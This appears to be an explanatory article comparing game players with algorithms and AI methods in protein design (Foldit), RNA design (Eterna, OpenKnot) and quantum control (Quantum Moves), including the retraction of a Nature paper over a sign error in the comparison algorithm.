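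Still, if two models explain the data about equally well, the one without overlapping atoms is more likely to be right. Some of the changes also corrected more serious errors. In the original model of a yeast protein called TIM44p, part of the chain was shifted along the density, so the wrong amino acids sat in each place. The model that began with the players moved one amino acid, a glycine, by 3.2 Å. That glycine is the same in all 1,522 related sequences the team checked, which suggests it matters to the protein. A biologist using the original model to study it would have had its position wrong.

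It is harder to say how much of this needed people. Most winning players combined work by hand with scripts, but some used only scripts and automatic tools, which Petrides and colleagues take as a sign that automatic fitting could improve considerably. They compared the players' models with the published ones, but not with the results of an automatic search on Foldit's own score, run tens of thousands of times per puzzle. That comparison would better show what people added. The players' models are useful either way. PDB-REDO now checks Foldit's database every week and uses a player's model unless the original fits the data decisively better. In the test, it accepted 42 of the 58.

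### Designing proteins that never existed

Protein design is the reverse of prediction, since the designer wants a shape and has to find a sequence that folds into it. For *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues gave Foldit players a stretched-out chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and a week to turn it into a new protein.

The first top-scoring designs were long helices with no core. They had very low energies in their intended shapes, but the same sequence may have an equally low energy in many other shapes and so never settle into one. The scientists added rules, including one that required a buried core, and got compact designs. They then tested 12 whose intended shapes matched Rosetta's predictions, and six folded.

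Those were all bundles of helices, because designs with sheets scored worse and competitive players had stopped making them. When the team capped the share of helix at half, players produced mixed designs that looked like an expert's, but only 4 of the 37 tested (11 per cent) folded properly. These designs showed that Rosetta underestimated the strain in rare backbone shapes. The team made the penalty for strain steeper, limited the loops to 19 reliable types and gave players better tools for building the backbone. Of the next 97 designs, 46 folded (47 per cent).

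Of 146 designs, 56 were stable. They came from 36 players and covered 20 different folds, one of which had never been seen in nature. Detailed structures of four of the designs were within 1.7 Å of what the players had drawn. Five of the stable designs were ones that players had marked as personal favourites, not top scorers.

The jump from 11 to 47 per cent followed changes to the score and the tools, not an increase in the number of players. But people knew the score was wrong only because of the players. Professional Rosetta users built their designs from pieces of natural proteins and had rarely explored the strained shapes. The correction went into Rosetta itself, so it also helps people who have never played Foldit.

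After AlphaFold came out, Foldit used it to check players' designs. Players could send a design to the server and see AlphaFold's predicted shape for the sequence, and Foldit told them to aim for at least 80 per cent on both confidence and similarity to their own model. A later version, described on Foldit's puzzle page, awarded a bonus of 2,000 points for a close match. This helps with the weakness of the energy score, because AlphaFold predicts what shape the sequence will take and doesn't just rate the shape the player wanted. In puzzles where the new protein had to attach to a target, however, AlphaFold predicted the shape of the player's protein alone, so it could show that the design would probably fold but not that it would bind.

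AI systems can now design proteins as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to all five targets tried. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested for small binding proteins bound their target. It compares this rate, 10.9 per cent, with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised AI design program from Baker's institute. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test.

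The players succeeded with 38 per cent of their designs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 with 10.9 per cent, but GPT-6.2 had the harder task, so these figures don't show that the players were better designers. The players' proteins only had to fold and stay in solution as single copies. GPT-6.2's had to bind to a particular patch on another protein, and a design that folded perfectly but missed the target counted as a failure.

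The hit rate also depends on the choice of targets, which weakens the comparison with RFdiffusion. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) that 18 of the 35 hits were against one target, IL-17A, and only one was against TrkA. In a second OpenAI experiment, about 70 per cent of redesigned antibody loops bound, but those designs started from antibody fragments that already worked. In all these projects, software or scientists chose which designs to test in the laboratory, so each rate depends on the selection as well as the design.

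A fair contest would give players and a model the same targets, the same filter and the same number of laboratory tests. The players' record shows that amateurs could design stable proteins at a good rate by 2019 standards, but without such a contest it gives no reason to think they could keep up with AI at designing binding proteins in 2026.

### Players against drug-design software

Foldit's drug-design mode, Drugit, lets players build a small molecule atom by atom inside a pocket of a protein. *Drugit* (Scott, Smethurst and colleagues, 2025) describes the mode's first full trial, on a protein called VHL that chemists use to mark other proteins for destruction. In the first round, the score had no penalty for greasy molecules, so players made very greasy ones until the team added a penalty.

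The trial drew about 6,500 compounds in all, and 160 players contributed at least one new compound. Software and professional chemists narrowed these down to 19, altering many along the way. One compound bound the protein, but weakly. It would take a concentration of about 182 micromolar (µM) to fill half of the protein's binding sites, while good drugs often need a thousandth of that or less. A crystal structure showed the compound in the pocket much as the player had intended, though with a different arrangement at one carbon atom.

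CACHE is a recurring blind contest to find molecules that bind to a given protein. It offers a better comparison because Foldit competes against teams of computational chemists. Each team chooses up to about 100 compounds from a commercial catalogue, and a laboratory tests them. Teams with promising compounds then choose similar ones for a second round, and a committee of industry scientists scores the results.

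The second CACHE contest targeted a site on the coronavirus protein Nsp13 with no known drug-like binder. The 23 teams chose 1,957 compounds between them, and Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025) reports a final hit rate of 0.7 per cent. In CACHE's official results, Foldit had the best single compound, with a score of 20.2 to the runner-up's 18.5, and came fourth on the total score of all its compounds.

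More than 150 Foldit players produced 7,598 compounds for the CACHE entry, according to Foldit staff member rmoretti in *Foldit does well at CACHE!*, and 1,411 of these were in the catalogue. The staff re-docked those with RosettaLigand, a program that estimates how a molecule sits in a protein, and kept the ones that stayed in place and had good predicted energies. The supplier made 76 of the compounds, and two went through to the second round, about the same rate as for the whole field (46 of 1,957). Foldit's high placing came mostly from one very good molecule. Players then designed variants of it, and three of those also bound.

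In the third contest, on another coronavirus protein, six of Foldit's 82 compounds were hits, or about 7 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for the field as a whole. Only one team had more hits. But the organisers had asked for molecules unlike the known ones, and the committee judged none of Foldit's six to be new. CACHE ranked Foldit sixth of 23 teams, behind four that each had a single hit with some novelty and one that had 11 hits with none. In *CACHE #3 and CASP Results Posted*, rmoretti wrote that the staff should have set up the puzzles to favour novelty more heavily. Players had built on fragments already known to bind, as the game encouraged them to do.

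Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *CACHE Challenge #3*, call it sobering that experts' strategies may do no better than online gamers, and conclude that human neural networks are so far "at least as creative as artificial ones". They add that some players may be experienced medicinal chemists and that specialised software filtered the players' molecules. "Creative" also seems the wrong word, because the six hits were all close to known compounds. But the players did show that they could find molecules that bind about as well as those of a good professional team.

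Nobody has separated the players' contribution from the software's. In the second contest, the Foldit group also entered a side event in which teams ranked everybody's compounds. It used only RosettaLigand, with no players, and came third. The players' compounds have not been compared with a random sample of the catalogue run through the same filter. Foldit's placings rest on very few molecules, and its results were about average in the drug-binding part of CASP's sixteenth round.

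### Foldit in 2026

In the puzzles Foldit listed in May 2026, players were working on the 164th structure in the series that repairs published models. They were also designing molecules to bind SF-1 and LRH-1, two proteins that switch genes on and off and that chemists have found difficult to target with drugs. Other puzzles repeated proteins from the game's early years, including a toxin from green mamba venom, so that the staff could see how much the newer tools help. Foldit's blog has recent posts about a spider toxin that might lead to a pain treatment and about an unsolved cryo-EM map of an ion channel. None of the May puzzles asked players to work out an unknown structure from its sequence alone.

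## Can AI now design RNA as well as experienced players?

AI methods can now match experienced players at designing RNA that folds into a chosen pattern. In a contest published in *Science* in August 2026, AI methods and players of the RNA-design game Eterna each solved more than 95 per cent of 57 difficult puzzles, judged by laboratory measurements. Twelve years earlier, Eterna's players had clearly beaten the design software of the time. But from the second round of the 2026 contest, both sides used an AI model trained on earlier experiments, many of which tested molecules that players had contributed, so it is hard to tell how well the players would have done without AI, or the AI without the players' contributions.

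### Finding a sequence for a shape

RNA is a chain built from four kinds of nucleotide, A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself because G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G pairs more weakly with U. Inverse folding is the task of finding a sequence that folds into a given pattern of pairs, called a secondary structure. One of the simplest targets is a hairpin of 12 nucleotides, in which four pairs form a stem and the remaining four nucleotides form a loop.

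| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should pair with | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | – | – | – | – | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Poor design | G | G | G | G | A | A | A | A | C | C | C | C |
| Better design | G | C | A | C | G | A | A | A | G | U | G | C |

There are 4^12, or about 16.8 million, sequences of this length. Six combinations of letters make a valid pair, and any letter can go in the loop, so 6^4 × 4^4 = 331,776 sequences could form all four pairs. But a good design also has to avoid other folds. The poor design can slip by one place and form three strong pairs in the wrong places, with position 1 pairing with 11, 2 with 10 and 3 with 9. If the better design slips by one place in either direction, none of its stem nucleotides lines up with one it can pair with.

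Early software treated RNA design as a search. According to *Solving the RNA design problem with reinforcement learning*, RNAInverse changes a nucleotide or a pair at random and keeps the change if the predicted fold moves closer to the target. Because it accepts only improvements, it can get stuck in a local minimum. NUPACK, a more elaborate program, tries to minimise the number of nucleotides in the wrong state, averaged over all the molecule's predicted folds. Both programs depend on a model of folding energies. If the model is wrong about a molecule, a design predicted to fold correctly can misfold in a test tube.

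### A game scored in the laboratory

Rhiju Das, a Stanford biochemist who had trained with Baker, launched Eterna in January 2011 with colleagues who included Adrien Treuille, one of Foldit's creators. Players choose the RNA letters for a target structure, and software predicts how the molecule will fold. Foldit's score comes from a calculation, but in Eterna's laboratory competitions, researchers made and measured the molecules, so players could learn each week where the energy model was wrong.

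*RNA design rules from a massive open laboratory* (Lee, Kladwang and colleagues, 2014) reports on Eterna's first laboratory competitions. Eterna had 37,000 members by then, but only those who had earned 10,000 points on practice puzzles could enter. Each week these players submitted designs and voted on them, and the laboratory synthesised the eight with the most votes. The players saw how those designs had performed before they voted again.

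The laboratory used a method called SHAPE, in which a chemical reacts with nucleotides that are free to move and mostly leaves paired ones alone. An enzyme then copies the RNA, and the copies show where the chemical has attached, which gives a reactivity for each nucleotide. A nucleotide that was meant to be unpaired got a point if its reactivity was above 0.25, and one that was meant to be paired got a point if its reactivity was below 0.5. The score was the percentage of nucleotides with a point, and repeat measurements differed by about 5 percentage points. The score was fairly lenient, since a nucleotide with a reactivity of 0.4 got a point whether it was meant to be paired or unpaired.

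In the first six months, players worked on six targets of increasing difficulty. The laboratory tested 189 of their designs and 65 from RNAInverse and NUPACK. On the first target, all of NUPACK's designs scored above 90, while many player designs scored below 70. By the third target, the best player design in the first round beat both programs. On the last two targets, the players' median first-round score was higher than either program's best.

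The players saw the experimental results and the programs didn't, so the comparison partly measured the benefit of that feedback. When the players relied only on the energy model, they lost to software that used the same model. They started winning after they learned from the experiments what the model left out. Many of the rules they wrote down, such as not repeating the same short run of letters, were ways to avoid wrong folds.

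To check that the players had learned something general, Lee and colleagues set nine new targets and allowed one round of designs for each. The players won again, as did EteRNABot, an algorithm built from five of their rules. Four of these targets contained a binding site for a small molecule called FMN, which provided a test that didn't depend on the SHAPE score. The site binds FMN only when it has the right shape, so

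K = K₀ × f

where K is the measured strength of binding, K₀ is the strength for the site on its own, and f is the fraction of molecules that fold the site correctly. If K is a hundredth of K₀, only 1 per cent of the molecules have the site in the right shape. The players' designs had higher binding constants than those of RNAInverse and NUPACK, both at their best and at the median.

Lee and colleagues tested only two programs. They left out two others, RNA-SSD and INFO-RNA, because those programs' designs usually contained runs of four or more Gs, which are hard to synthesise. Within those limits, the comparison is strong evidence that the players were better than the software of the time, because it includes new targets and an independent test.

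### A hundred puzzles on a computer

In February 2016, The Scientist's *Gamers Publish Paper* reported that Eterna players had for the first time led a scientific article about RNA design, the game's subject. The article, *Principles for Predicting RNA Secondary Structure Design Difficulty*, introduced 100 puzzles now called Eterna100. Top players had solved all of them, and the best algorithm solved 54.

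According to *DesiRNA* (2025), the puzzles range from 12 to 400 nucleotides and include features that are hard for software, such as short stems, large loops and symmetrical shapes with many chances to mispair. *EternaBrain* points out that developers had typically tested earlier algorithms on simpler structures, so the benchmark exposed a weakness.

But the Eterna community had chosen the puzzles after testing them with expert players and several algorithms. A puzzle that no player could solve would have made a poor benchmark, since it might have had no solution. The players' perfect score was therefore largely a result of how the puzzles were chosen. The algorithm's score of 54 is more informative, but it measures performance on puzzles that players had found interesting or hard, not on the mix a biologist would need.

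A design counted as a solution if ViennaRNA, a standard folding package, predicted that it would fold into the target. ViennaRNA's developers later revised their energy values, and some puzzles that players had solved under the old version had no known solution under the new one. The Eterna team changed those puzzles and released the new set as Eterna100-V2. A score on Eterna100 therefore means little without the software version. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. *RNA design via structure-aware multifrontier ensemble optimization*, which tests a later algorithm on the set, runs each method five times and reports both the number of puzzles solved in at least one run and the average number solved per run.

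Eterna100 is a good test of search when the scoring rules are known in advance. Lee and colleagues had tested a harder problem, designing RNA that folds correctly when nobody has an accurate model of the folding rules.

### A draw on vaccine stability

The Covid pandemic led to another comparison. An mRNA vaccine carries the instructions for making a protein. Most amino acids can be encoded by more than one triplet of RNA letters, so a huge number of sequences encode the same protein, and some fold more tightly than others. Water breaks RNA down mostly where it is unpaired, so tightly folded mRNA should last longer in storage.

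In August 2020, the Das Lab reported that either players or algorithms could make any mRNA vaccine at least twice as stable. The algorithms were RiboTree, developed by Christian Choe, and LinearDesign. The figure was a prediction from a model of how RNA degrades, so it shows that people and software could do about equally well on a calculated objective. This is roughly what one would expect, because LinearDesign can find the coding sequence with the lowest predicted folding energy without trial and error, and players can at best match it on that score. Players could still contribute by noticing what the score left out.

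### The OpenKnot contest

In a pseudoknot, nucleotides in a loop pair with nucleotides outside that loop. In the pattern XXX..YYY..xxx..yyy, the Xs pair with the xs to make a hairpin, and the Ys in its loop pair with the ys beyond it. Many natural RNAs with important functions contain pseudoknots, including some that viruses use to control how cells read viral genes. The version of ViennaRNA in the original game could not predict pseudoknots.

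Townley, Kladwang and colleagues (2026), in *De novo design of RNA pseudoknots with deep learning*, compared players with automatic methods on 57 pseudoknots over four rounds. Laboratory staff measured the designs with SHAPE and gave each an OpenKnot score from 0 to 100. As He and Sun (2026), in *Struct2SeQ*, explain, this score is the average of two percentages:

OpenKnot score = (match over all nucleotides + match over nucleotides in crossing pairs) / 2

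The second percentage, for the knot alone, prevents a design from scoring well if it gets the easy stems right but misses the knot. A design that matches the target at 94 per cent of all its nucleotides but only 82 per cent of those in the knot scores 88. Townley and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if a design scored above 90.

The target in puzzle Q19 has five hairpins. Four of their loops "kiss", or bind to each other in two pairs, while the fifth stays free. *De novo design of RNA and nucleoprotein complexes* (Favor, Quijano and colleagues, 2025) describes a design whose kissing loops had low measured reactivity and whose free loop had high reactivity, as the target required. The team, from Baker's institute, entered a method that generates a three-dimensional backbone from random noise and then chooses letters for it.

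| Round | Targets | Could designers use RNet? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | No | Most automatic methods did worse than players |
| 2 | The same 17 | Yes | Players and each AI method tested solved at least 80 per cent of the targets they attempted |
| 3 | 20 new ones, up to 100 nucleotides | Yes | Players 19, AI methods 19 |
| 4 | 20 new ones, 117 to 240 nucleotides | Yes | Players 19, AI methods 19 |

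In Round 1, 11 targets came from RNAs whose structures scientists had already solved, and players had proposed the other six. Designs that stayed close to the natural sequence often scored poorly. For example, one target came from a bacterial RNA that senses a small molecule, and one of its long stems hardly forms without that molecule, which was absent in the contest. Every design that kept more than 90 per cent of the natural sequence scored below 80. Some players found very different sequences that scored above 90, as did MPNN-fixbb, a neural network that chooses a sequence for a fixed backbone. The other five automatic entries did worse than the players. Townley and colleagues call all six "AI methods", although they include two versions of Rosetta.

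After Round 1, the team noticed that a neural network called RibonanzaNet, or RNet, could predict the experimental scores fairly well, particularly for bad designs. RNet takes a sequence and predicts how reactive each nucleotide will be, so a designer can discard bad designs before anyone makes them. For *Ribonanza* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues carried out chemical mapping, the family of methods that includes SHAPE, on two million RNA sequences, and Eterna was the largest source of those sequences. In an online competition, 755 teams then built models to predict the reactivities, and He and colleagues combined ideas from the best models in RNet.

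In Round 2, the players had RNet inside the game, and the developers of four AI methods used it too. *RNA sequence design and protein–DNA specificity prediction with NA-MPNN*, for example, describes ranking candidates by how well RNet's predicted structures matched the target. All the groups did much better than in Round 1, with no significant difference between them. RNet probably explains much of the improvement, but everyone had also seen the Round 1 results for the same 17 targets.

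Rounds 3 and 4 removed that second advantage by using new targets. Half of the Round 3 targets came from structures that players had proposed, which if anything should have favoured the players. The original sequences worked for only 4 of the 20 long Round 4 targets, so designers could not rely on making small changes to them. Each side still solved 19 targets in each round. P16, in Round 3, was the only target in the contest that nobody solved, so the players and the AI methods must have missed different targets in Round 4.

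### An AI trained against RNet

Struct2SeQ, which joined the contest in Round 3, learned to design RNA by trying to please RNet. It builds a sequence one letter at a time. When the sequence is complete, RNet predicts its pairs and reactivities, and each position t earns a reward:

r = (1 if the pairing is right, otherwise 0) × (1 if the reactivity is right, otherwise 0)

The network learns to estimate Q, the total reward it can expect from adding a particular letter and continuing as well as possible. During training, it moves each estimate towards

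r + γ × (the highest Q available at the next position)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This allows it to choose a letter that helps little now but makes a good fold possible further along. Foldit's best players did something similar when they accepted a worse energy for a while, although Struct2SeQ learned to do it from a very large number of practice designs.

He and Sun also trained a version rewarded only for correct pairing. In computer predictions, it solved 19 of the 20 Round 3 targets, one more than the version also rewarded for the right reactivities, but it did much worse than that version in the laboratory. As with Eterna100, success on the computer was a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

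### Testing the designs in other ways

SHAPE shows whether a nucleotide is paired but not what it is paired with, so a molecule could score well with the wrong partners. To rule this out, Townley and colleagues changed the nucleotides in each pair, first separately and then together.

In one design, position 38 was a G that should pair with a C at position 61. Changing only the G to a C leaves two Cs facing each other, and changing only the C to a G leaves two Gs, so either change should disturb the fold. Making both changes restores the pair with the G and C swapped, so the reactivities should return to normal. They did, which is good evidence that the two nucleotides were paired.

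The team ran this test on the players' top design and each AI method's top design for all 20 Round 3 targets, making more than 10,000 sequences in total. A design passed if the test confirmed at least 80 per cent of its stems. AI passed on 18 targets (90 per cent) and players on 15 (75 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant. Even if AI had passed on every target where the players did and on three more, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight.

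Both rates are lower than the 95 per cent that the players and the AI methods each reached on the SHAPE score, so that score somewhat overrated the designs, especially the players'. The players had only one design per target, so they were also at a disadvantage in the mutation test if the 90 per cent includes every target that at least one AI method passed.

Townley and colleagues used cryo-EM to look more closely at one target. They chose P20, an Eterna player's proposed structure called Kissing Multiloops, because its short linkers should hold it rigid enough to image. Of the eight molecules they started with, four clumped together or failed to fold during purification, including the players' design, Rosetta's and one of the two from Struct2SeQ. A fifth, from a method that generates its own backbones, formed all its stems, but copies of it joined in pairs through kissing interactions between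 their loops.

The remaining three came from gRNAde, MPNN-fixbb and the other version of Struct2SeQ. All three formed the seven intended stems in single molecules. The sharpest image, of gRNAde's design, had a resolution of 2.9 Å. The three designs' three-dimensional folds were unlike any known RNA and did not match AlphaFold 3's predictions. In the two sharpest images, the researchers also found extra contacts between nucleotides that were apparently not part of the designs. The AI designs clearly did better than the players' on this target, but it was only one target, chosen because it was suitable for imaging.

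### How equal were the two sides?

The AI score of 19 out of 20 combines several methods, and a target counts if any of them solved it. The players' score of 19 is also a combined total. Each player, like each AI method, could submit up to 20 designs per target, so ten players who used their full allowance would have had 200 attempts to one method's 20. This way of counting is very lenient, because 20 independent designs that each had only a 10 per cent chance of working would produce at least one success 88 per cent of the time. The scores show that both sides could find working designs, but they are weak evidence of how often a typical design works.

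He and Sun's comparison takes more account of consistency. For each target, it compares the score that the best fifth of each group's designs reached. On the long targets of Round 4, the Struct2SeQ version trained on reactivities did significantly better than the players (p = 0.024), while the version trained on pairing alone was about level with them (p = 0.84). The players did significantly better than the automatic methods from other developers. On this measure, the result depended on which method the players were compared with, so it was not an overall tie.

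But the winning Struct2SeQ designs arrived after the organisers had released the first Round 4 results, so He and Sun had more time to develop their method. They also had far more designs to choose from than the players did, because Struct2SeQ generated 98,000 sequences per target after training for 15 hours on 256 graphics processors. He and Sun note that the players weren't given the reactivity constraints that Struct2SeQ was trained on. They also suggest that players usually make small changes to the starting sequence, although some of the best player designs in Round 1 shared less than half of their letters with it.

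The cutoff of 90 also affects the totals. Townley and colleagues chose it to allow for measurement error, since SHAPE gets about 10 per cent of nucleotides wrong even in RNAs with known structures. That is sensible, but they acknowledge that the number is arbitrary. Favor and colleagues used the equivalent of 80 for a later set of their own designs, and 42 out of 50 passed. The mutation test is more reassuring than any particular cutoff, because it used a different method and the two sides were still close.

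The published success rates for gRNAde, a neural network from the University of Cambridge, depend heavily on what is counted. Joshi, Gianni and colleagues (2025), in *Generative inverse design of RNA structure and function with gRNAde*, report a success rate of 95 per cent, equal to human experts, compared with 70 per cent for other automatic methods. An updated version of the 2023 paper that introduced the method, *gRNAde*, reports 50 per cent for gRNAde and 35 per cent for Rosetta in an earlier round. The 50 per cent comes from 200 individual designs. The 95 per cent probably counts targets, since 19 out of 20 is 95 per cent.

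If it does, the comparison with other methods is 19 targets against 14. A five-target gap, all in gRNAde's favour, would be just large enough to be statistically significant against a single rival. Townley and colleagues, who include gRNAde's developers, generally found no significant difference between the best versions of gRNAde, MPNN and Struct2SeQ. He and Sun report that a version of gRNAde that needs no three-dimensional input did well on the short targets and poorly on the long ones. The 95 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that gRNAde reached the players' level on shorter pseudoknots, but not that it was better than the other leading AI methods.

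RNet complicates the comparison between people and AI more than any of these details do. From Round 2 onwards, both the players and the AI methods used this AI model, which had learned from experiments on players' sequences. If both sides use the same predictor to throw out bad designs, their results will tend to become more alike, whatever their skill at producing designs. In Round 1, the only round in which neither side had RNet, the players beat most of the automatic methods. To find out how much of the later tie was due to RNet, the organisers would need to set new targets and have some players and some AI methods work without it.

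## Was the players' lead real, or was the algorithm badly chosen?

In 2016, physicists at Aarhus University in Denmark reported that players of their game Quantum Moves had succeeded at a problem in quantum physics where standard algorithms failed. The players' lead came from a programming error, a stray minus sign in the algorithm they were compared with. Once a computer scientist removed it, the algorithm beat every player. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2020. By then the team had built a second game and compared its players with working algorithms. The players did about as well as the best standard methods, and their attempts were good starting points for an algorithm to improve.

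### Carrying an atom without spilling it

In one design for a quantum computer, a grid of light holds single atoms in place, and a tightly focused laser beam, called an optical tweezer, carries one atom to another. The move has to be quick because atoms soon lose the quantum states that store information, but moving the tweezer too fast disturbs the atom.

In the game's most-played scientific level, Bring Home Water, the atom appears as a liquid in a well on the right of the screen. The liquid is deepest where the atom is most likely to be. The player drags a second well, the tweezer, to collect the liquid and carries it back to a target area on the left. Moving the mouse sideways moves the tweezer, and moving it up or down changes the tweezer's depth. The liquid has to be still when it arrives. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (Lieberoth, Pedersen and colleagues, 2015) explains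 that a sloshing atom has extra energy, which would cause an error in the computer's calculation.

The measure of success is fidelity:

F = |⟨target state | final state⟩|²

Fidelity is the probability that a measurement would find the atom in the target state. The team wanted at least 0.999. If errors are independent, a computer that makes 100 moves at that fidelity completes them all without error about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent at a fidelity of 0.99.

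A slow move reaches 0.999 easily. As the time gets shorter, good paths become rarer, and below a minimum time, called the quantum speed limit, there are none. A method's own speed limit is the shortest time in which it reaches 0.999, so lower is better. Times for the first game are in units of 0.39 milliseconds.

### The claim in *Nature*

*Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2015; published in *Nature* in April 2016) compared the players with an algorithm called KASS. KASS started from a seed, a rough path for the tweezer made by adding random waves to a steady trip out and back. It then improved the seed with the Krotov method, a standard optimiser in quantum control. It began at a time of 0.40, where the problem is easy, then repeatedly squeezed its solution into a slightly shorter time and improved it again.

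The team ran KASS on about 2,400 seeds, for six hours each. The algorithm did not reach a fidelity of 0.999 at times shorter than 0.29. About 300 people had played the level roughly 12,000 times, and at short times some of their solutions were better than the algorithm's, although their fidelity was too low for a quantum computer. When the team used the players' paths as seeds for a computer to refine, the shortest time at which a solution reached 0.999 fell to 0.20. Another method, HILO, used seeds that copied the general shape of the refined player solutions, and lowered that time to 0.19.

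Sørensen and colleagues concluded that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails". The algorithm had made about 740 million trials, some 60,000 for every play, so it seemed to have had ample opportunity to find a good solution. Tommaso Calarco, a physicist, called the result "really mind-blowing" in Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. He had helped develop CRAB, one of the algorithms that had done worse than KASS. Jacob Sherson, who led the project, said in the same article that the games "force you to form a quantum intuition".

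### Forty knobs

Dries Sels, a physicist at Boston University and Harvard, showed that a much simpler algorithm could solve the problem. Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, kept the tweezer at its greatest depth and searched only for its positions:

1. Divide the move into 40 time steps, and give each one a random position out of 128.
2. Pick a time step at random. Leave the other 39 alone, calculate the fidelity for all 128 positions at that step, and keep the best.
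3. Do the same for every other step, in random order. This makes one sweep, or 5,120 fidelity calculations.
4. Keep sweeping until a whole sweep changes nothing.

Mathematicians call this coordinate ascent, and Sels called his version stochastic ascent because of the random order. *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (Grønlund, 2019) compares it to turning 40 knobs one at a time, each to the setting that gives the highest score. The method is fast because it can reuse most of the calculation. To test positions at step 17, the algorithm needs the atom's state after step 16, and the state that steps 18 to 40 would turn into the target. It calculates both once and uses them for all 128 positions. A sweep took a few seconds on a laptop, and many runs finished after about four sweeps.

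Stochastic ascent accepts only improvements, so it gets stuck in local optima, as the simplest search did on the row of twelve positions. That hardly matters in this problem. When Sels ran it from 100 random starts at a time of 0.1, which is too short for a good solution, the final paths were all different, but their fidelities were all between 0.531 and 0.536.

Sels also found a good path with almost no searching. When the tweezer speeds up, the atom feels a force pushing it back, like a passenger in a lift. A tweezer of depth A and width σ can hold an atom of mass m only if its acceleration stays below A/(mσ√e). A smooth trip over a distance L in time T needs a maximum acceleration of 6L/T², so the trip must take at least

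T = √(6mLσ√e / A)

With the game's values, this comes to between 0.092 and 0.102, which is where fidelity starts to rise sharply in the simulations. Paths based on this reasoning beat virtually all the players. The formula doesn't contain Planck's constant, which appears wherever quantum effects matter, and Sels concluded that the problem was almost entirely classical. Players probably did well because they knew how to carry a full glass of water, which takes no quantum intuition.

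Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus, repeated Sels's work and tried two other standard methods. One was an ordinary version of Krotov, the method behind KASS. The other was GRAPE, which calculates how a small change in each position and depth would affect the fidelity, then adjusts them all together by a small amount to raise it. Quantum physicists had been using GRAPE since 2005, but the *Nature* paper didn't mention it.

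| Method | Shortest time with a fidelity of 0.999 |
|---|---|
| KASS, as published | 0.29 |
| Player seeds, refined by computer | 0.20 |
| HILO, with seeds modelled on refined player solutions | 0.19 |
| GRAPE from random seeds | 0.20 |
| GRAPE or Krotov, seeded from their own best earlier runs | 0.16 |
| Stochastic ascent from random seeds | 0.16 |

Grønlund allowed a maximum tweezer depth of 160, against 150 for the 2016 algorithms, but by Sels's formula this shortens the time by only about 3 per cent. Stochastic ascent also had some help from theory, because its depth was fixed at the maximum. GRAPE started without that help, from completely random positions and depths, and still did as well as the refined player seeds.

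The fifth row is the most damaging for the original claim because it shows that players weren't needed to find the useful pattern. Grønlund plotted the best GRAPE solutions on top of one another, saw the common pattern (go to the atom at once, then come back slowly with some shaking), and used it as a new seed. The Aarhus team had done much the same with the players' solutions to create HILO.

### Seeds, and a minus sign

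Grønlund had asked the Aarhus team for its code to find out why KASS did so badly, but he first got a rebuttal. Mølmer and Sherson (2019), in *(Of course) algorithms beat gamers at solving quantum control problems*, replied that their earlier paper had never said players could solve the problem to the required accuracy. They wrote that its key finding was that player solutions were valuable as seeds for an algorithm, or as a guide to the general shape of a good solution. They saw no contradiction with the success of Sels's and Grønlund's methods.

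They were right about what the players alone had achieved. But a seed is valuable only if the algorithm can't easily find an equally good one itself, and the evidence that it couldn't was the failure of KASS.

The code arrived almost half a year after Grønlund had asked for it. Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, traced the failure to one line. With the tweezer at position p, its effect at a point x is

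V = A × e^(−32(x − p)²)

To improve the depth A, the program needs the derivative of V with respect to A, which is e^(−32(x − p)²). The code had a minus sign in front of this expression, so KASS always adjusted the depth in the wrong direction and gradually switched off the tweezer that was supposed to carry the atom. At long times, KASS needed so few adjustments that better positions made up for the loss, but at shorter times the fidelity collapsed.

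Grønlund removed the minus sign and ran the program again from about 50 of the original seeds. The corrected program beat every player solution, even though its other settings had been chosen for the faulty version.

The players' seeds had escaped the fault because the team had refined them with a different version of KASS, which could barely change the depth and also ran for 25 per cent more iterations. The players had started with deep tweezers and the random seeds with shallow ones, which accounted for much of the players' apparent skill. The *Nature* paper had also credited the players with exploring two strategies, one of which moved the tweezer past the atom before coming back. Grønlund found only the other one in the players' raw solutions. The refining program had produced the overshooting strategy to compensate for tweezers that were too shallow and that it couldn't deepen.

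Mølmer and Sherson withdrew their reply in December 2019, and *Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at its authors' request. ScienceAtHome's own account, *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, says that the team had compared players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". When the team reran the comparison, the algorithm alone did about as well as the player seeds had, a milder result than Grønlund's. The team also acknowledged that small tests could have exposed the error before publication; a plot of the tweezer's depth would have been enough.

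The error was easy to miss because failure caused by a bug looks much like failure on a hard problem, and CRAB and another method had done even worse than KASS. Running GRAPE would have shown which kind of failure it was.

### The game again, with working algorithms

The team had already released Quantum Moves 2 in 2018. *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control* (Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) used new code to compare players and algorithms on three problems. One was a version of Bring Home Water, and the other two involved a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they behave as a single wave. In Splitting, the player divides the condensate between two wells. In Shake Up, the player shakes it into a particular higher-energy state.

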